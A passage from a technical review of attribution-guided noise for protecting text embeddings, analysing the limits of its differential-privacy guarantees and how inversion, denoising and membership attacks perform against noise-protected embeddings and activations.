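| Jacobian-guided reshaping | Eigenvalues of squared Jacobians | Public task model's outputs | Directions with low scores | Released feature vector | Yes, also with random directions |
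| IDG-DP | IDG | Person and activity outputs | High scores in the text, low scores in the algorithm | Identity and training records | Yes |
| TextCrafter | None; learned perturbation | Detector of personal information | Wherever the reward is highest | Text behind an embedding | Yes, but none without the detector |
| FedSVA | Shapley values | Privacy risk | High scores | Clients' training data | Constant noise, but at a higher level |

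## What the privacy guarantee covers when noise follows the scores

Most of the evidence so far concerns particular attacks. A formal guarantee would also cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, and Tsai and colleagues prove one for the Mahalanobis mechanism, which SPARSE uses to add its noise. The proof is correct, but the distance it uses between two texts depends on the scores, and it assumes that the scores don't depend on the private text.

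### The proof for a fixed covariance

The mechanism adds noise z with density C·exp(−ε‖z‖_M), where ‖z‖_M = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) and C is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The proof compares how likely a released vector y is under two texts, x and x′:

1. The ratio of the densities is C·exp(−ε‖y − φ(x)‖_M) divided by C·exp(−ε‖y − φ(x′)‖_M).
2. C cancels, which leaves exp(ε‖y − φ(x′)‖_M − ε‖y − φ(x)‖_M).
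3. By the triangle inequality, the exponent is at most ε‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖_M.

The guarantee is metric local differential privacy, with distance measured by the Mahalanobis norm. The argument is the same as for isotropic Laplace noise, except for the definition of length.

Steps 2 and 3 both need the same Σ for x and x′. C depends on the determinant of Σ, so it would not cancel if the two texts had different covariances. The triangle inequality applies only when the same norm measures all three lengths.

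### What ε means in a dimension with little noise

A dimension with a score of zero has an entry of about 10⁻⁶ in Σ. A difference of v in that dimension therefore adds |v|/√10⁻⁶, or 1,000|v|, to the Mahalanobis distance when the other dimensions match, so ε = 10 gives the protection that ε = 10,000 would give under Euclidean distance. If two embeddings differ by 0.01 in that dimension only, isotropic noise at ε = 10 limits the likelihood ratio to exp(0.1), about 1.1, while the Mahalanobis mechanism limits it to exp(100), about 10⁴³, which is effectively no protection.

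The guarantee is stronger than usual in dimensions with high scores. If 77 of 768 dimensions receive nearly all the noise, their entries in Σ are about 10. Distances in those dimensions shrink by a factor of √10, so ε = 10 gives them about the protection that ε = 3.2 usually would.

Noise that follows the attribution scores can strengthen or weaken the protection of a private fact, depending on how completely the scores locate the dimensions that encode it. The table uses the example of two notes that differ in one diagnosis and have embeddings 0.1 apart.

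| Noise at ε = 10 | Share of the squared difference in the 77 noisy dimensions | Limit on the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Irrelevant | 2.7 |
| All on the 77 dimensions | 100% | 1.4 |
| All on the 77 dimensions | 99% | About 10⁴³ |
| Mostly on the 77 dimensions, no entry of Σ below 0.1 | 99% | 1.6 |

With perfect scores, the selective mechanism gives a better privacy guarantee than isotropic noise, but if the scores miss 1% of the squared difference, the guarantee becomes meaningless.

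The last row suggests that the constant 10⁻⁶ causes much of the trouble, rather than selective noise itself. With a minimum entry of 0.1, the noise in low-scoring dimensions has about a third of the isotropic standard deviation, instead of a thousandth. Xu and colleagues set such a minimum by mixing their covariance with the identity matrix. Raising the minimum also adds noise to dimensions that may matter for search.

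Tsai and colleagues argue that the two mechanisms give comparable guarantees at the same ε, "differing only by data-independent constants". They prove that

‖v‖₂/√n ≤ ‖v‖_M ≤ ‖v‖₂/√c,

where ‖v‖₂ is ordinary length and c is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of Σ, which for a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries. The inequalities are correct, and the constants don't depend on the data. But with n = 768 and c = 10⁻⁶, they are 0.036 and 1,000, and they multiply the exponent. Constants of that size may not matter in a statement about asymptotic behaviour, but they matter a great deal to a hospital that has to choose ε.

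The Mahalanobis mechanism would have to run at ε = 10·√c = 0.01 to guarantee in every direction what isotropic noise guarantees at ε = 10. The dimension with the least noise would then get as much as under isotropic noise, and every other dimension would get at least as much. The same calculation works for any covariance Σ, so none can match the isotropic guarantee with less noise in any direction. Selective noise preserves utility by giving up guaranteed protection in some directions, which may be sensible, but only if those directions hold nothing private.

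Equal ε therefore doesn't mean equal protection across mechanisms. In the comparisons between SPARSE and isotropic noise, it means equal total noise, because of the rule that fixes the trace of Σ. The leakage figures are valid measurements at equal noise, but they aren't a comparison of defences with equal guarantees.

### When the covariance depends on the text

Now let text x have covariance Σ and text x′ have covariance Σ′. Writing ‖·‖_Σ for the norm that belongs to Σ, the density ratio becomes

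√(det Σ′ / det Σ) · exp(ε‖y − φ(x′)‖_Σ′ − ε‖y − φ(x)‖_Σ).

The determinants come from the two normalizing constants, which no longer cancel. If y moves away in a direction where Σ gives more noise than Σ′, the first length in the exponent grows faster than the second, and the ratio grows without limit, so no finite ε can cover every y.

For example, texts A and B might both have the one-dimensional embedding 0. The distance between them is then zero, so a metric guarantee requires their output distributions to be identical. But if A gets Laplace noise of scale 1, with density ½·exp(−|y|), and B gets noise of scale 2, with density ¼·exp(−|y|/2), the ratio of B's density to A's is ½·exp(|y|/2). This ratio is 0.5 at y = 0, 74 at y = 10 and about 11,000 at y = 20. Large outputs are rare, and an adversary who sees one output can correctly tell A from B only 62.5% of the time. With a hundred such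 independent coordinates, the adversary would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

IG scores computed separately for each sentence create this problem. With a zero baseline, each score has the coordinate's own value as a factor, so the noise covariance leaks information about the embedding. Suppose the target function is F(e) = e₁ + e₂, with text A at (0.1, 0) and text B at (0, 0.1). Each text's scores equal its embedding, so almost all of A's noise goes to dimension 1 and almost all of B's to dimension 2. For each text, the standard deviations in the two dimensions differ by a factor of about 1,400. An adversary can tell A from B by checking which released number is larger in magnitude. Lowering ε doesn't help, because it increases the noise in both dimensions by the same factor. Isotropic noise would hide the difference at a low enough ε.

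SPARSE-WB may have this problem, since its description leaves open whether each text gets its own IG scores. If each text does, the theorem doesn't apply, and the ε values in the results only indicate how much noise was added. If all texts share one set of average scores, the theorem applies with the weak guarantee described above.

The main version of SPARSE has the same weakness if someone chooses the mask after reading the text. If a hospital applied a disease mask only to notes that mention a disease, the pattern of noise would reveal which notes those are. Separate masks for single words, like those Tsai and colleagues trained for weekdays and cities, would reveal more. An adversary could train similar masks on public sentences and test which one best explains the released vector. To avoid this, the hospital has to apply the same Σ to every note, including those with no sensitive words.

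### Smooth sensitivity

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) analyse the same problem for private databases in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, the full version of a 2007 conference paper. The local sensitivity of a statistic at a given database is the most the statistic can change when one person's record changes. If noise is scaled to local sensitivity, many databases need very little of it, but the amount of noise then reveals something about the database.

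*Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) illustrates the failure with a median. In a version with five people, each record is 0 or 1. The database 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 has median 0, and changing any one record leaves the median at 0. Its local sensitivity is zero, so it gets no noise and the released answer is exactly 0. Changing one record gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, which also has median 0, but one more change could make the median 1, so this database gets noise. Any answer other than exactly 0 therefore rules out the first database. A dimension whose attribution score is near zero in one text and high in another exposes the text in much the same way.

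Nissim and colleagues instead scale the noise to a smooth upper bound on the local sensitivity. This bound changes by at most a fixed factor when one record changes. *Achieving Differential Privacy using Methods from Calculus* (2018) extends the approach from databases to general metric spaces, the setting required for embeddings.

With Laplace noise, smoothness is not enough for a guarantee that never fails. Even between scales of 1 and 1.01, the density ratio grows without limit, though more slowly than between scales that are further apart. Noise with heavier tails avoids this. The density of Cauchy noise, for example, falls off as the inverse square of the distance, and the ratio between scales 1 and 2 always lies between ½ and 2.

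This method would be hard to apply to attribution scores. If F is linear and the baseline is zero, moving a coordinate from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles its score but barely changes the embedding. A smooth version would have to raise most of the small scores, which are the ones that preserve utility. Small changes also add up across dimensions. If the scale of independent Cauchy noise changes by 1% in each of 768 dimensions, the limit on the ratio is 1.01⁷⁶⁸, or about 2,000. None of the defences described so far smooths its scores in this way.

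### Fixed, public and budgeted scores

The simplest remedy is to choose Σ before seeing any private text. For a concept such as diseases, the defender can train the mask, or compute average IG scores, on public sentences, and then use the resulting Σ for every note. The defender can also train the attack model on public text, since an outside adversary would have to do the same. The proof then holds, and the defender can publish Σ without weakening the guarantee. But a single covariance can't adapt to each note, and public sentences may not resemble the hospital's notes.

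Ha and colleagues state this condition for their Jacobian-guided noise. Their theorem requires the defender to fix the directions, noise factors and length limit before processing any private input. The defender may tune these settings only on public data with public models. Ha and colleagues contrast this with an earlier task-aware method that trains its encoder and decoder on unprotected private data when the model is nonlinear.

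Their guarantee is also stronger than the one for the Mahalanobis mechanism. The method shrinks long vectors to fit inside a fixed ball, so a standard mechanism can protect any two points in that ball with the same ε. The final rescaling uses only public information, so it can't reveal anything more. The result is ordinary local differential privacy, in which ε doesn't depend on distance or direction. At ε = 7.5, the setting in the photograph experiments, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1,800. This protection is weak, but it applies to every pair of inputs.

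Phan and colleagues instead compute their relevance scores from the private data and count this step against the privacy budget. Computing the noisy average scores uses ε₁, adding the noise they guide uses ε₂, and protecting the labels uses ε₃. These amounts add up even when a later stage depends on the output of an earlier one, so the total is ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

The noise on each average has scale 2d/(|D|·ε₁), where d is the number of features and |D| the number of records. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, this is about 0.026/ε₁. If the three stages shared a total budget of 0.25 equally, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.44, on scores that run from 0 to 1. This would hide most differences between pixels, so the small gain in accuracy at that budget is harder to attribute to the scores.

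The approach depends on averaging over many records. For a single 768-dimensional embedding, the noise scale would be 1,536/ε₁, which would make the scores useless. Budgeted scores therefore suit a trusted organisation that holds a whole collection, but not a data owner who scores each text separately.

The proof also seems to have a gap. The noise scale is based on the assumption that replacing one record changes only that record's contribution to the averages. But Phan and colleagues compute the scores with a classifier trained without noise on the same records, so replacing one record could change the classifier and therefore the scores of all the other records. Using a classifier trained on public data would close this gap.

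### What attribution scores reveal by themselves

An adversary may also obtain the scores directly, for example from a file stored next to the embeddings. If F is an attack model's probability for "intubated", an adversary who knows the baseline can add up the IG scores and, by completeness, recover the model's confidence.

Individual scores can reveal even more. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of privacy attacks that use model explanations. In one, researchers used exact Shapley values to reconstruct a person's exact inputs to a linear regression. IG scores would reveal just as much for a linear attack model with a zero baseline, because dividing each score by its weight recovers the embedding, as long as no weight is zero. A noise defence might take the absolute values of the scores and rescale them, which removes the signs and the overall scale. But if the embedding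 has length 1, the adversary can recover the scale, leaving only the signs unknown.

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested whether attribution scores reveal race and sex. They used four datasets, which cover census records, criminal defendants, law students and credit card applicants. For each, they trained a neural network on an ordinary task, such as predicting income, and computed IG scores with the average record as the baseline. They then trained an attack model to predict race or sex from the scores, using records that the first network had not seen. The table gives the average F1 score over the four datasets, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best. The last column is for an earlier attack that used only the network's predictions.

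| Race and sex among the network's inputs? | Attribute | From IG scores | From predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Race | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Yes | Sex | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| No | Race | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| No | Sex | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations give an attacker more than predictions do. For IG, these averages support that conclusion only for race when race was an input. Most of the gain for race comes from the data on criminal defendants, where F1 rose from 0.69 to 1.00. When race and sex were not inputs, the IG scores gave no advantage on average.

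Uneven group sizes also inflate some of the figures. On the credit data, precision for race stayed near 0.70 with almost every attack, which suggests that about 70% of applicants had the value the attack targeted. Predicting that value for everyone would give an F1 of 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 the attack achieved with IG scores.

The case where the sensitive attribute is an input is more relevant to a noise defence, because every embedding dimension is an input to the attack model. Each dimension's score therefore depends directly on its private value. None of these studies includes a comparable test on text embeddings, but the linear example shows how complete the leak could be.

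### Scores and membership in the training data

Attribution scores can also show which records trained the model. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, studied image classifiers that had learned from a large public collection before further training on a smaller dataset. The adversary wants to know whether a given image was in the smaller dataset, and works as follows:

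1. Train several substitute models with the image and several without it.
2. Compute the image's attribution scores under each model, and record their variance across pixels.
3. Compute the variance under the target model, and check whether it fits the first group of models better than the second.

The idea is that training tends to move images away from the boundary between classes. Small changes to those images then affect the prediction less, so the images' scores vary less.

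On CIFAR-10, the attack on IG scores identified 5.7% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. An older attack, which applied one variance threshold to all images, identified 1.1%, about the same as guessing. Attacks on other attribution methods identified more, with 12.0% for gradient times input and 10.3% for the plain gradient. On photographs of house numbers, the IG attack identified only 2.6%. Over all images, the IG attack was weak, with an AUC of 0.59 compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the danger is to the few records that an adversary can identify with confidence. Training with differential privacy made these attacks much less successful while keeping the classifiers accurate.

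In a noise defence, the scores could reveal the training data of the attack model that supplies them. A hospital that trains this model on its own notes could expose those notes by publishing the scores, even if it never releases their embeddings. Training the attack model on public text removes this risk too.

### When a defence exposes its scores

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways for an adversary to obtain an explanation, and each has a counterpart in a noise defence:

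- *The service returns it.* A hospital might send the noise covariance along with each vector, so that the recipient can correct similarity scores for the noise.
- *The attacker computes it.* With the public embedding model and some example sentences, an adversary can train a similar mask or attack model and estimate a fixed Σ.
- *Someone else's copy leaks.* Scores kept in a log or database could be stolen together with the embeddings.
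- *An insider has access.* A contractor who tunes the defence may see the scores for individual notes.
- *The owner publishes a general summary.* A research team might release the average scores for a concept so that others can repeat its work.

Exposing the scores does little harm if Σ is fixed and comes from public data. It reveals which dimensions have little noise, but the guarantee already assumes that the adversary knows this. Scores for individual texts need the same protection as the embeddings. Deleting these scores after adding the noise would prevent a direct leak, but the released vector would still carry the noise pattern they produced.

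## Attacks on noise-protected embeddings

Selective noise has only a weak formal guarantee, so the evidence that it protects embeddings comes mainly from experiments in which an attack fails. An attack can fail because the noise destroyed the information or because the attack works poorly on noisy input. Measured leakage is therefore a lower bound, since a better attack can recover more information.

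### Fixed, retrained and denoising attackers

Tests on noisy embeddings use three kinds of attacker:

- *A fixed attacker* trains on clean embeddings and applies the same model to noisy ones.
- *A retrained attacker* knows the noise distribution and trains on embeddings with the same kind of noise.
- *A denoising attacker* also estimates the clean embedding, then reconstructs the text from that estimate.

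*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that a defence should be tested against an adversary who knows how it works and designs the attack after the defence is fixed, practising on defended models. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) found that many defences were still being tested only against weak attacks or attacks not adapted to them. Both papers concern attacks on training data, but the same reasoning applies to embeddings.

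Testing a defence with fixed attack settings can make it look much safer than it is. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) reconstructed faces from image classifiers' training data. They changed only the attack's loss function and learning rate, which researchers usually keep the same for every defence. Against one defence, this raised the success rate from 10.5% to 69.2% on the same classifier.

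Shuffling the dimensions of text embeddings has a similar effect. When Tang and colleagues did this, Vec2Text's ROUGE-L score on financial news fell from about 93 to 8. They don't describe retraining the attack, either here or in their tests of TextCrafter. ALGEN, an attack that is fitted to protected embeddings, lost only about a sixth of its score when researchers shuffled the dimensions. The two studies used different data and may have shuffled differently. However, a fixed reordering removes no information, so any protection it gives depends on the attacker not adapting.

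Keeping the noise level secret doesn't help much if an adversary can query the embedding service. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* calculates that ten queries with the same text are enough to estimate the standard deviation of Gaussian noise to within about 1%.

### Removing noise without seeing clean embeddings

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (August 2026) studies an attack on a service that adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every embedding dimension. The attacker can submit texts and receive their noisy embeddings, but can't see inside the embedding model or obtain clean embeddings from it. The attacker has one noisy embedding of the private text.

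Vec2Text does poorly in this setting because it improves its guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the target's. The two embeddings carry independent noise, so the noise in their difference has twice the variance. With 768 dimensions and σ = 0.01, that noise has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one embedding. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so later corrections increasingly reflect the noise.

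The new attack passes both embeddings through a denoiser h, a network that turns a noisy vector y into an estimate of the clean one. Training would normally compare this estimate with the clean vector. The attack instead uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a statistical result from 1981:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − nσ².

Here n is the number of dimensions, and div h(y) sums how fast each output changes with its own input. The first term grows as the denoiser moves the vector further, and the second grows as it lets more noise through. Averaged over the noise, the formula equals the denoiser's expected squared error. For example, a denoiser that changes nothing has a first term of zero and a divergence of n, so the formula gives nσ², the expected squared length of the noise.

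The table gives results for GTR-base at σ = 0.01. Word F1 measures the word overlap between the reconstruction and the original, ignoring order.

| Attack | BLEU | Word F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean embeddings, for reference | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| Fixed Vec2Text | 13.5 | 50.1 |
| Retrained Vec2Text | 19.2 | 58.1 |
| Denoiser, trained separately | 36.2 | 72.1 |
| Denoiser, tuned together with the inversion model | 48.8 | 77.2 |

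Retraining alone recovers little of the BLEU score lost to noise, whereas the full attack reaches 78% of the clean score. The retrained and denoising attackers have access to the same kind of data and the same noise distribution, so the gap comes from the design of the attack. A defence that withstands retraining may therefore still fail against a better-designed attack. The separately trained denoiser removed only 29% of the squared error in the embeddings but nearly doubled BLEU, so distance from the clean embedding poorly predicts how much text an attacker can recover.

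The full attack, trained at σ = 0.01, also worked at other noise levels, with BLEU scores of 49.3 at σ = 0.005, 46.3 at 0.015 and 39.7 at 0.02. The study tested standard inversion only at 0.01, so the size of the attack's advantage over it at other levels is unknown. The study also tested no level above 0.02, but a defender might well choose one between 0.02 and 0.1, since Morris and colleagues found that search still worked well at 0.01 and failed at 0.1.

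On medical exam questions, BLEU was 48.7, compared with 17.4 for retrained Vec2Text. On news articles it was 7.9, though clean embeddings gave only 10.2. The study didn't count how many names or diseases the reconstructions contained.

Many real attackers would have an easier task. If a hospital uses a public embedding model, an outside attacker can compute clean embeddings of other texts, add noise to them and train the denoiser to recover the clean versions. The attacker can also embed each guess without noise. Releasing several noisy copies of the same note's embedding helps the attacker too, because averaging four copies with independent noise halves the noise.

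### Attacks with few leaked examples

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) studies an attacker with at most 1,000 leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The attacker trains a text generator on embeddings from their own model, then uses the leaked pairs to fit a linear map from the victim's embeddings to their own. With 1,000 leaked pairs and clean GTR embeddings, the attack reached a ROUGE-L of 38.3, compared with 10.3 for Vec2Text trained on the same number of pairs.

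Mild Gaussian noise barely affected ALGEN, whose reconstructions are rough to begin with and so have less fine detail to lose than Vec2Text's. In a separate test on short sentences, noise of 0.01 per dimension lowered ROUGE-L for GTR from 37.4 to 34.4. Noise of 0.05 lowered it to 22.3, but also reduced accuracy on a classification task from 60.5% to 46.5%.

Chen and colleagues' results for differential privacy contradict their conclusion that no existing defence works. With Laplace noise and a related mechanism, the attack's ROUGE-L score was between 10.9 and 13.4 for all five embedding models, compared with 12.4 for random vectors. They count the defences as failures because the attack kept more than a quarter of its original score, but it keeps about as much with random vectors, so it did no better than guessing. They also report that classification accuracy at ε = 12 was almost the same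 as without noise.

The private information may still have been in the embeddings. The classifier could learn from up to 540,000 examples, whereas the attack had at most 1,000 pairs to fit 768 weights for every output dimension. With so few noisy pairs, a linear map fits much of the noise, and an attacker with more pairs might succeed. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero2Text* that standard defences, including differential privacy, fail against an attack that needs no training. That claim needs the same comparison with random vectors.

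### Gaussian noise on intermediate activations

Protecting text with noise is harder when the adversary receives one vector per token. In split inference, a phone runs the first few layers of a language model and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack called ActInv, in which the server knows the phone's part of the model and searches for an input whose activations match the ones it received.

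On medical consultations, ActInv recovered 98% of the tokens sent through the small model Qwen3-0.6B without noise, 91% at a noise level of 0.1 and 3% at a level of 1. With Falcon3-1B, it recovered more than 92% at every level up to 0.1 and still recovered 68% at 1. The strongest noise also ruined the server's answers. In one example, the server answered a question about why people enjoy being scared with a reply about the profitability of an investment.

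ActInv is a fixed attack, since it doesn't account for noise. It probably still works well on noisy activations because few token sequences produce activations close to those received, and random noise seldom shifts them towards a different sequence. A sentence embedding has to fit the whole text into one vector, so noise should hide individual words more easily than it does in activations. The noise levels aren't comparable because activations and sentence embeddings have different scales.

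### Three attacks on SPARSE

Tsai and colleagues tested the learned-mask version of SPARSE against Vec2Text and two other attacks, GEIA and MLC. GEIA generates a sentence from the embedding in one pass, and MLC is the small network that predicts whether a given word is in the text. They fine-tuned or trained each attack on noisy embeddings from each defence. The table gives leakage on STS12.

| Attack | No noise (%) | Isotropic, ε = 5 (%) | SPARSE, ε = 5 (%) | Isotropic, ε = 10 (%) | SPARSE, ε = 10 (%) |
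|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | 60.1 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 22.3 | 19.3 |
| GEIA | 25.3 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 20.6 | 15.8 |
| MLC | 53.2 | 19.4 | 17.6 | 32.7 | 29.6 |

At ε = 5, SPARSE lowers leakage by 93% for Vec2Text, 72% for GEIA and 67% for MLC. Vec2Text is the strongest attack on clean embeddings but the weakest at ε = 5, where MLC finds four times as many sensitive words. Vec2Text's 4.3% leakage therefore greatly understates how much sensitive information remains in the embeddings. The paper's main results also understate it, because they use Vec2Text as the default attack.

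Guided noise also has a smaller advantage against the simplest attack, MLC. At ε = 5, SPARSE leaks 41% less than isotropic noise against Vec2Text, but only 9% less against MLC. Tsai and colleagues take the results to mean that complex attacks are more sensitive to noise. Thus, if an attack doesn't recover a readable sentence, that is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is safe.

Simple attacks are easier to carry out because the attacker needs to answer only one question. Suppose two notes differ in one diagnosis, their embeddings are 0.1 apart, and the attacker knows everything else in the text. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per dimension moves the vector by about 0.28, nearly three times the distance between the embeddings. But only the noise along the line between them can confuse the attacker, and it has a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker therefore picks the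 right note more than 99.99% of the time, and still does so 84% of the time when the noise is raised to 0.05 per dimension.

The comparison is weakened by a leakage measure that counts correct detections but not false alarms. A word classifier that marked every word as present would score 100%. The paper doesn't report MLC's false alarms or its score without an embedding, so some of the 17.6% may come from guessing.

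### The missing test of score-guided noise

No published attack seems to target attribution-guided noise on stored text embeddings. The closest attack, which Bell tested on a language model's internal vectors, used the noise covariance Σ to defeat noise whose strength varies by direction.

Fan, Wang and colleagues discuss a related attack on their own defence, PriPert, which zeroes the activation entries chosen to make the server's reconstruction as inaccurate as possible. With half the entries zeroed this way, the ActInv attack recovered 31% of tokens from general questions sent through Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 86% when the phone zeroed the smallest half instead. They note that an adaptive attacker would ignore the zeroed entries, but argue that ActInv already does so because it uses cosine distance.

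This argument is mistaken. If the true activation is (1, 1) and the server receives (1, 0), the true activation's cosine similarity to the received vector is 0.71, while that of the wrong candidate (1, 0) is 1. ActInv therefore scores the wrong candidate higher. An attack that compared only the surviving entry would score the two equally and could use other evidence to choose between them. PriPert may therefore protect less well than the test suggests.

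For score-guided noise, the corresponding attacker would give little weight to the noisy dimensions and rely on the less noisy ones. The next table applies this to the two notes whose embeddings are 0.1 apart. The total noise variance is the same in every row, and the guided noise is added to a tenth of the dimensions. One attacker picks the nearer note by ordinary distance, while the other uses Σ to weight each dimension by its reliability.

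| Noise | Share of the squared difference in noisy dimensions | Ordinary distance | Distance using Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, 0.05 per dimension | All | 84% | 84% |
| Guided | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Guided | 99% | 62% | 100% |
| Guided, no entry of Σ below 0.1 | 99% | 63% | 68% |

Guided noise looks better than isotropic noise against an attacker who ignores Σ, even when the scores miss part of the difference. But if the scores miss just 1% of it, an attacker who uses Σ always succeeds, unless every dimension gets a minimum amount of noise.

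A full test would give the attacker the noise covariance Σ and retrain two attacks, one on all dimensions weighted by reliability and one on only the dimensions with little noise. Repeating the test with isotropic noise and with shuffled attribution scores would show whether the scores themselves improve protection. The attacks should include a simple word classifier and a denoising attack, since each did better on noisy embeddings than retrained Vec2Text.

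If SPARSE applies the same Σ to every text, a network trained on its noisy embeddings can learn which dimensions carry little noise. If nine tenths of the dimensions had been nearly free of noise, MLC should have recovered almost as many words as from clean embeddings, unless those dimensions held little information about the words. At ε = 5, it recovered a third as many as from clean embeddings, only slightly fewer than with isotropic noise. The most likely explanation is that the mask spread noise over much of the embedding, although MLC may also have trained too briefly to find the low-noise dimensions.
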